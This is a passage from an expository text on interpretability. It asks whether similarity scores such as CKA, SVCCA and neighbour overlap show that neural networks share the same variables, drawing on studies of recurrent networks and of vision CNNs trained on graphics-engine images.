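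Such agreement is limited evidence about whether, or how, the networks encode a particular designed variable. Koepke and colleagues give an example in which a vision network matches a photograph of a car to cars in the same pose, while a language model matches it to captions about the same car model. If a simulator's designed variables were object type and pose, two networks' nearest neighbors could overlap substantially because both encode type, even if neither encodes pose. Both could also encode pose exactly, but with so little variance that it hardly affects which examples are closest.

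Neighbour overlap is more useful for comparing a layer with the designed variables, because it tolerates curved relationships. Linear CKA was only 0.43 between the raw angle of the pendulum and the layer that stores that angle as its sine and cosine. The neighbour overlap for the same pair is about 0.997 with 1,000 evenly spaced angles and k = 10, because only the few examples next to the jump in the raw angle have different neighbours. But the overlap is low for layer B, because examples with nearly the same z₁ and z₂ usually have very different values of e, which puts them far apart in the layer.

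### Recurrent networks that solve the same task

If agreement between networks were a good guide to shared variables, networks that demonstrably hold the same variables should score as similar. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, provide a large test of this. They trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks:

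- remembering the last non-zero value of each of three inputs, which can be +1 or −1
- producing a sine wave at a requested frequency
- keeping a running sum of one of two noisy inputs while ignoring the other

The networks covered four architectures, two activation functions (tanh and ReLU), three sizes and several strengths of regularisation. Nearly all learned their tasks with low error, and their outputs were weighted sums of the units' activity. A linear probe could therefore read the task variables from any of these networks for the memory task and the running sum.

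SVCCA nevertheless separated the networks by architecture and by activation function in all three tasks, and CKA grouped them similarly. To see whether the networks also worked differently, the researchers looked for fixed points, which are states that a network stays in, or nearly stays in, while its input is constant. In the memory task, a typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three remembered values, and unstable ones that routed its activity between them. The researchers compared graphs of which fixed points led to which others. By this measure, all the architectures had very similar solutions. In the sine-wave task, the networks had one fixed point inside each oscillation, again with no systematic differences between architectures.

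So networks with a largely shared mechanism scored as systematically different, though their scores were not necessarily low, because groups can separate clearly even when every pair is fairly similar. The comparison is also somewhat biased toward finding agreement in the fixed points, because a graph of fixed points leaves out the geometry that SVCCA measures, and because the researchers excluded networks with an unusual number of fixed points (fewer than 10% in the memory task). In the running-sum task, the arrangement of fixed points also differed between activation functions, and the simplest architecture stored the sum along one direction while the others spread it over many.

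A comparison with untrained networks is harder to reconcile with the argument from agreement. Maheswaranathan and colleagues gave the inputs of the running-sum task to trained and untrained networks of the simplest architecture. The average canonical correlation was sometimes higher between a trained and an untrained network than between two trained networks with different activation functions. Across many networks, trained and untrained ReLU networks were on average more similar to each other than to tanh networks. Here the activation function affected the score more than learning the task did, so a shared learned variable was not the best explanation of a high score.

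### Networks trained on different designed variables

*Vision CNNs Trained to Estimate Spatial Latents Learned Similar Ventral-Stream-Aligned Representations* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) kept the network design fixed and varied the task, unlike the recurrent-network comparison, which varied the design. The researchers used a 3D graphics engine to make 1.3 million images, each showing one object at a random position and angle against a random background. The engine recorded the object's distance, horizontal and vertical position, three rotation angles, category (one of 117) and object model (one of 548). The researchers then trained image networks on the same images to report different sets of these variables, such as distance alone or category alone.

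Networks trained only on distance predicted activity in the primate visual system almost as well as networks trained on category. Their average score was 0.399, compared with 0.412 for the category-trained networks and 0.238 for untrained ones. Two networks can match the same brain activity equally well in different ways, so the researchers compared the networks directly, computing linear CKA at four layers of a ResNet-18 on 2,000 new images.

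The networks were very similar in the early and middle layers, where two networks with different targets were often at least as similar as two with the same target and different random seeds. The networks diverged in the late layers, and those trained on rotation diverged most.

Xie and colleagues suggest that a network trained on one variable also learns others that vary in its training images. CKA alone could not test this, because shared inputs also raise the score. They therefore trained more networks on images that all showed the same category, or in which the object was always centred, and applied linear probes to all the networks using the same test images. Networks that had seen the full range of categories encoded category better in their intermediate layers, even though they were trained to report distance, position or rotation. Similarly, networks that had seen objects in varied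 positions encoded position better in those layers.

This is the most favourable case for the argument from agreement, since networks with different targets scored as similar and did hold some of the same designed variables. But it took probes to identify those variables. The probes also revealed an exception in the last two layers of the networks trained on category, where position was harder to decode if it had varied more during training. These networks had encoded position in their middle layers and then partly discarded it, so agreement with another network in the middle layers would have been a poor guide to what was left at the output.
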